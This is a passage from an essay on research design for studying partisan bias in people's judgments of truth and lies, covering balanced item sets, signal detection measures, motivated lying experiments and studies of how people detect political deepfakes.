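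Most of the models in these three studies are small or have since been replaced, and newer ones may well do better. A model is already useful for discarding obviously partisan items before people see the rest, but it can't supply the 1,680 judges. Hoq and Weninger's models always gave the same answer to the same prompt. Even if the answers varied randomly, simulating more Democrats would only give a more precise estimate of the model's prediction of what Democrats would say.

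### Crossing congruence with truth

Researchers who study how people judge politicians can't avoid politics. They can still keep from mistaking partisan bias for skill at detecting lies by using equal numbers of true and false statements that favour each side.

Garrett and Bond's study is an example of an unbalanced set. Every two weeks for six months in 2019, they picked ten true and ten false political stories that had spread widely on social media, and asked a panel of about 1,200 Americans to judge statements based on them. They measured the slant of the statements but deliberately did not balance it. The left was favoured by 65% of the true statements and 23% of the false ones, and the right by 10% of the true statements and 46% of the false ones.

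The judge in the earlier worked example has a d′ of 1 and thresholds of −0.5 for congruent statements and +0.5 for incongruent ones. We also assume a threshold of zero for statements that favour neither side. On this mix of stories, she would get 74% right if she were a liberal and 61% if she were a conservative, and the 13-point difference would come entirely from the stories.

Conservatives in the study were worse at telling true statements from false ones, and the mix of stories explained part of the difference. Garrett and Bond measured sensitivity on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They estimated that an average participant would score 0.63 if 10% of the true statements favoured their side, and 0.77 if 90% did. Conservatives still did worse after the researchers adjusted for the mix.

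Garrett and Bond point out that a balanced set makes it easier to compare how biased the two sides are, but no longer represents what people see online. Researchers who want to know how well informed voters are need the mix people actually see. Lie detection researchers usually want to measure an ability, so for them this drawback is small.

Equal numbers of headlines may not balance the two sides, because twenty that favour Democrats might do so more strongly than twenty others favour Republicans. This is one more reason to pretest. For accuracy scores, though, it matters more that the true and false headlines within each side are equally slanted. If they are, a difference in strength between the sides makes one party's supporters look more trusting but hardly affects their accuracy.

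Balancing removes the link between what judges prefer and what is true, but leaves the judges as biased as before. Jackson and Hoewe's experiments were not balanced in this way, since every article contained misinformation. Partisans rated an article as less accurate when its slant clashed with the slant of the news outlet they had chosen. Petrova describes this as becoming better at spotting false claims, but without ratings of accurate articles for comparison, the partisans may only have become more suspicious.

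### Recording what judges already think

A researcher can also ask judges what they already believe about a subject and adjust for their answers, as Bago and colleagues did with climate change. This removes the part of the party gap that comes from differences in the prior beliefs the questions measure, but not any part that comes from unmeasured beliefs or from the direct effect of judges' wishes on their verdicts.

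The best time to ask judges about their beliefs is before the task, because judging a statement can change what they say they believed all along. But a question about crime just before a politician's claim about crime may make them wary. Asking in a separate session some days earlier would avoid both problems. Researchers who need to know only the judge's party can ask afterwards and make the question less conspicuous. Perez Santangelo and Solovey placed their party question between questions about exercise and vegetarian diets.

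### Hiding the speaker

Removing the speaker's name and party removes bias caused by opinions about the speaker, but not bias caused by what the statement says. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement by the American Psychological Association, cites evidence for both kinds. People judged misinformation more accurate when it came from a source on their own side, and Americans were more likely to believe false stories that criticised the party they opposed. A party gap also remained in Woon's surveys when respondents did not know who was speaking.

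Perez Santangelo and Solovey did not hide the politicians, so the large shift in threshold they found reflects opinions of both the politician and the claim.

Hiding the speaker's identity works for written statements and transcripts, but not for studies of whether people can detect a politician's lies from the politician's face or voice.

### Treating items as a sample

The statements in an experiment are a small sample of the ones the researcher could have used. If one of ten pro-Republican statements happens to sound absurd, people may appear to distrust Republican claims in general. *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size* makes a similar point about the people who tell the lies. They vary more than judges do, so an experiment with only a few of them may not replicate, however many judges take part.

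The usual solution is a model with random effects, which estimates how much judges and items vary instead of assuming that they are all alike. In a simplified version of the model that Perez Santangelo and Solovey used, the probability that a judge calls an item true is

P("true") = Φ(d′T − c), where c = c₀ + u + v − bK

Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a probability. T is +½ for a true item and −½ for a false one, and K is +½ for a congruent item and −½ for an incongruent one. c₀ is the average threshold, u is how far this judge's threshold is from that average, and v is how far this item shifts the threshold. The partisan bias is b. A fuller version also lets d′ vary between judges and items, and the party gap vary between items.

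The model uses every answer at once, so it also works when each judge has rated only a few items. It gives a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty in b, so a few odd statements are less likely to be mistaken for a general finding. It doesn't remove any of the judges' bias or correct an unbalanced set.

### The missing experiment

All this assumes that neutral topics reduce partisan bias in lie detection. The obvious test would randomly assign judges to neutral or partisan topics and compare their verdicts on truths and lies, but no such experiment seems to have been published.

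The closest evidence comes from ratings of news headlines. Participants in Hoq and Weninger's data rated neutral headlines the most accurate. Headlines from their own side scored 0.70 points lower, and headlines from the other side scored 1.20 points lower. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) reports a similar result, with neutral headlines 0.59 points above left-leaning ones and 0.42 above right-leaning ones. Liberals and conservatives both gave neutral headlines the highest ratings.

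If this also holds for lies told by individuals, switching to neutral topics would remove the gap between the parties but might also make everyone more trusting. But the neutral headlines were about different events and may simply have been more plausible. Average ratings also don't show whether people were better at telling true headlines from false ones, and no speaker was trying to deceive anyone.

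Garrett and Bond found that liberals and conservatives performed more similarly in periods when more of the true stories were neutral. This is consistent with neutral material reducing partisan bias, but the news determined the mix of stories, so those periods may have differed in other ways.

Researchers could design a proper test without much difficulty by adapting the weekend-plan experiments. Each writer would describe both true and false plans, some with a political side, such as going to a party rally or a Pride march, and some without, such as going to a wedding. The researchers would match the two kinds of plans for how common they are. Judges from both parties would then each read either the political plans or the others.

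The researchers would need about 770 judges from each party for each kind of plan, with each judge giving one verdict, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the two party gaps. They could also compare d′ for the two kinds of plan to see whether people detect lies about neutral subjects as well as they detect lies about politics.

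## What neutral topics leave in and what they take out

A neutral topic, such as a stranger's plans for Saturday, removes the judge's stake in the subject. But even if Democrats and Republicans gave identical verdicts, those verdicts could still be biased by the judges' feelings about the speaker or by jobs that have taught them to expect lies. Lies about neutral topics may also differ from the ones politicians tell, which limits what researchers can conclude from them.

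### Preferences about the speaker

In *Black and White Lies*, Lloyd, Hugenberg and colleagues (2017) report six studies with 605 participants in total. Participants watched videos of Black and White college students describing people they knew, and party politics played no obvious part in the videos. They saw each student twice, once lying and once telling the truth, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *White People Show Race Bias When Judging Deception*.

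White participants believed the Black students more often than they believed the White students. Their answers to a questionnaire about wanting to avoid prejudice, whether out of principle or for fear of disapproval, predicted this difference. Black participants also believed the Black students more often, but their questionnaire answers did not predict this. In one study, the researchers manipulated the speakers' apparent race and found similar effects, so the Black students' manner probably doesn't explain the result.

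A judge who wants to be fair to Black people has a preference about the answer, so this could be motivated reasoning in Kunda's sense, even though none of the judges cared about the topic. Some judges may also have suspected a lie and clicked "truth" anyway.

The last study recorded eye movements. White participants looked at the "lie" button sooner when the speaker was Black, even though they eventually chose "truth" more often. Lloyd and colleagues interpret this as a first impulse to disbelieve, followed by overcorrection. A glance is weak evidence of belief, since people might also look first at the answer they are anxious to avoid. But if the interpretation is right, people judging in a hurry could show the opposite bias, and a relaxed experiment would poorly predict how a tired police officer treats a Black suspect.

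Zanette, Hagi Hussein and Malloy (2023), in *Adult's veracity judgments of Black and White children's statements*, found a similar pattern with 593 American adults. Each participant read two stories in which a seven-year-old denied cheating on a spelling test or damaging a laptop. The evidence was ambiguous, and a photo and a name indicated whether the child was Black or White. Both White and Black participants leaned towards believing the Black children, but not the White ones. The strength of this tendency depended partly on how much participants wanted to avoid prejudice, and whether their own principles or fear of disapproval motivated them.

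Such a bias can also look like skill at detecting lies. Suppose Black speakers tell 70% of the truths in a set and 30% of the lies, and a judge believes 65% of Black speakers and 50% of White speakers whether or not they are lying. She will get 53% right, close to the average in Bond and DePaulo's collection, without being able to tell lies from truths. Lloyd and colleagues avoided this problem by having every student both lie and tell the truth.

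### Judges who expect lies

A judge's job can affect her acceptance threshold too. Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's Guilty!*, showed 49 law enforcement investigators taped interviews with crime suspects, asked about their training and experience, and analysed their verdicts with signal detection theory. Investigators with more training or experience were no better at telling truth from deception (d′), but they seem to have had a higher threshold for accepting a statement as true.

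Under the bell-curve model, an investigator with the same d′ as Bond and DePaulo's judges, but a c of +0.17 rather than −0.17, would catch 61% of liars instead of 48%. She would also disbelieve 52% of honest people instead of 39%, and her overall accuracy would be the same.

The cause of the investigators' suspicion is unclear. Training may have taught them to see deceit, or suspicious people may be more likely to seek training and stay in the job. Meissner and Kassin also warn that what officers learn before an interrogation may bias their view of the suspect. Neutral topics might not make such judges more trusting, so a researcher who asked police officers and students to judge statements about weekend plans would still need to report d′ and c separately.

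### The speaker's stake

Neutral topics could also make lies harder to detect. Velutharambath and colleagues, whose participants argued for factual claims they did or did not believe, acknowledge that signs of deception tend to be subtler when little depends on the lie. They cite research suggesting that the signs are clearer in face-to-face encounters with serious consequences. Recordings of such encounters are scarce, partly for legal and ethical reasons, so most research on detecting lies in text uses low-stakes material.

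In their own arguments, common verbal signs of lying, such as fewer references to oneself, had negligible correlations with deception. In some other English datasets the correlations were statistically significant but still small, and which signs correlated with deception varied by dataset.

Weak cues make experiments expensive. To have an 80% chance of showing that judges do better than guessing on a balanced set, a researcher needs roughly this many independent judgements:

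n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (accuracy − 0.5)²

With a d′ of 0.23, an unbiased judge gets 54.6% right, and an experiment needs about 935 judgments to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that from guessing (in a two-sided test at the 5% level). If a duller topic halved d′, accuracy would fall to 52.3% and the experiment would need about 3,730 judgments. Researchers who collected fewer might find no skill and wrongly conclude that people have none.

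But a neutral topic can still have high stakes. Contestants on *Golden Balls* could lose thousands of pounds on a promise that had nothing to do with politics. Conversely, Velutharambath and colleagues class opinions on abortion and the death penalty as low-stakes material, because participants who misstate their views in a study face almost no consequences. Researchers want judges who don't care which answer is true and speakers who care a lot about being believed. Paying speakers can make them care more without affecting the judges' neutrality, though research budgets rarely cover sums large enough to make speakers afraid of losing them.

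### Lies that suit the listener

Money doesn't reproduce everything about political lying, because politicians usually know what their audience would like to hear. Thaler (2021), in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, tested whether people take advantage of this. He recruited 750 American social media users, split evenly between Democrats and Republicans (including people who leaned towards either party), and made half of the users senders and the other half receivers.

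One question gave the rate of violent felonies among US citizens in Texas, 213 per 100,000, and asked whether the rate among undocumented immigrants was higher or lower. Receivers stated how likely they thought each answer was to be correct. Senders learned the correct answer and chose whether to send a true or a false message. They made a separate choice for each of 11 beliefs the receiver might hold, from 0% to 100%, so Thaler could compare the messages sent to Democrats and Republicans who had the same prior belief. Receivers then rated how likely each message was to be true.

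Some senders were more likely to win $100 if the receiver rated their message as more truthful. Others earned nothing from these ratings. The table shows how much more often the paid senders lied when the falsehood suited the receiver's party than in three other situations. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Compared with | Extra false messages (percentage points) | Range |
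|---|---|---|
| Truth suited the receiver's party | 7.1 | 0.8 to 13.4 |
| Sender did not know the receiver's party | 7.2 | 2.7 to 11.7 |
| Neutral topic | 4.9 | −0.8 to 10.6 |

The comparison with neutral topics is the least certain of the three, since its range includes zero. Paid senders also lied often about neutral topics. In the data for that comparison, 32% of all their messages were false. The receiver's party had no significant effect on unpaid senders or on a third group, who competed to seem more truthful than another sender.

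In a second experiment, senders picked one of two messages from a computer, and their choice did not affect what the receiver saw or earned. Paid senders were 14.5 points more likely to pick the false message when it suited the receiver's party than when the true message did. Most senders were willing to pay to learn the receiver's party on political questions, but not on neutral ones.

These lies were based on a mistaken idea of the receivers. Senders in the first experiment predicted that receivers with no prior leaning would rate welcome messages 30 points more likely to be true than unwelcome ones, but the actual difference was about 2 points. People in Reins and Wiegmann's experiment also overestimated how partisan others were.

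Receivers didn't seem to expect paid senders to lie more. Whether or not the sender was paid, receivers rated welcome messages 7.1 points more likely to be true than unwelcome ones, mostly because of their prior beliefs about the questions.

Lies tailored to what the receiver wants to hear change how suspicious a sensible receiver should be. If the truth suits the receiver's party half of the time, the paid senders' average rates imply that about 31% of welcome messages were false, compared with 28% of unwelcome ones. A receiver with no prior view of the answer should therefore have been slightly more suspicious of welcome messages. Researchers can't study this with neutral topics such as weekend plans, because the liars don't know which plan a judge would like to be true.

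### Whether political material shows more or less

If Bhattacharya and colleagues are right about political deepfakes (fabricated recordings of real politicians), a low score might reflect the judges' politics more than their ability to detect deception. But researchers use political deepfakes because people worry about their effect on elections, and an experiment about mountaineers can't show whether that worry is justified.

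*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which 2,215 people judged whether speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump were real or fabricated. In one experiment, 1,006 people got 58% right from transcripts, 65% from audio and 74% from video with sound.

The advantage of video over text may be much smaller for ordinary lies, because participants had to decide whether the politician had really given the speech, not whether he believed what he was saying. A deepfake can have badly matched lips or an unconvincing voice, while a real video of a politician lying has neither. Researchers who use transcripts to keep out bias may therefore lose less of the evidence than this result suggests.

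People who read only a transcript have to judge whether the speech sounds like something Trump or Biden would say. Someone who follows politics closely may do well at this without being any better at detecting deception.

Groh and colleagues had planned to test whether motivated reasoning matters more for video than for other media, using the participant's party, the speaker's party and the content of the speech. They left this analysis out of the published paper, explaining that it would not test motivated reasoning directly. That is reasonable, since differences in scores between the parties could also come from prior beliefs. But the analysis would still have shown readers how large those differences were, and the first experiment had a good sample for it, with 255 Democrats and 246 Republicans.

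Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) report on partisanship in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*. Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes their two experiments with 5,724 Americans. In the first, participants scrolled through a news feed that sometimes included an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic presidential candidate. It deceived 42% of those who saw it as a deepfake video, 44% of those who heard it as audio and 42% of those who read it.

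In the second experiment, participants tried to identify the deepfakes among eight news videos. The parties disagreed more about the real videos than about the fakes. Half of Republicans and 20% of Democrats believed a real recording in which Barack Obama hinted at a deal with the Russian president after the election. For a real clip of Trump urging caution about COVID-19, the figures were 81% and 58%. If both parties were equally good at telling real clips from fakes, their thresholds for judging a clip real were 0.84 apart for the Obama clip and 0.68 apart for the Trump clip. These gaps are similar to those in experiments on political headlines.

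Lucas attributes the pattern to motivated reasoning, but differences in what participants already knew could also explain why the gaps were larger for real videos. Republicans may have been more likely to remember Obama's embarrassment from the news, an advantage they couldn't have had with events that never happened. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask participants whether they had seen each clip before, or use real footage that had never been broadcast.

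A sample's politics can also make a video seem harder or easier to judge. Groh and colleagues used the Obama clip in an experiment where 63% of participants preferred the Democrats and 22% the Republicans. Participants mistook it for a fake more often than any other real video. At the rates in Barari's experiment, 35% of an evenly divided group of partisans would recognise the clip as real, but only 28% of a group with Groh's mix would, a difference due to the mix of partisans rather than their ability to spot a deepfake.

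Bhattacharya and colleagues therefore have a good reason to distrust political material as a measure of skill. But results from neutral material don't necessarily apply more widely. Only 21% of Barari's participants recognised a deepfake of Hillary Clinton discussing a tax plan, while 89% recognised one of Trump announcing his resignation. A gap this large between two political videos suggests that the choice of items can matter as much as the choice of topic.

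### Choosing material for the question

To measure how well people detect lies, researchers should usually start with neutral topics. Each speaker should tell both truths and lies, so that a judge's feelings about the speaker can't change the judge's score much. Speakers also need a reason to want to be believed. If judges still perform at chance, researchers should check whether the statements contained any usable cues before concluding that people lack skill. One way is to test whether another method, such as an algorithm trained on other speakers, can detect the lies.

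Neutral topics are also useful for first tests of an aid, such as a warning label or an algorithm's prediction. If people ignore the aid when they have no stake in the answer, they will probably ignore it when it contradicts their party. Success on neutral topics is less informative, because a partisan may follow only the advice she likes. Barari and colleagues found that information about deepfakes and reminders to be accurate only sometimes reduced the deepfakes' effects, and did so only partly. Before recommending an aid for political claims, a researcher therefore needs to test it on such claims too, with the correct advice favouring each side equally often.

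Researchers who want to predict how the public will judge political claims need political material from the start, because partisan bias is part of what they are trying to predict. The sample should match the public's politics, and the mix of claims should roughly match what people encounter. Researchers also have to decide whether to mention deception, because asking about it can make people suspicious.

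In their last experiment, Groh and colleagues asked 200 people only what came to mind after each speech, and participants expressed suspicion about 32% of the deepfake videos. Other participants, who had been asked directly whether videos were fabricated, correctly identified 72% of deepfakes made the same way. Part of the difference arises because writing down a suspicion takes more conviction than choosing "fake" from two options. Even so, a researcher who relied on the 72% would probably overestimate how often people notice a deepfake when nobody has told them to look for one.
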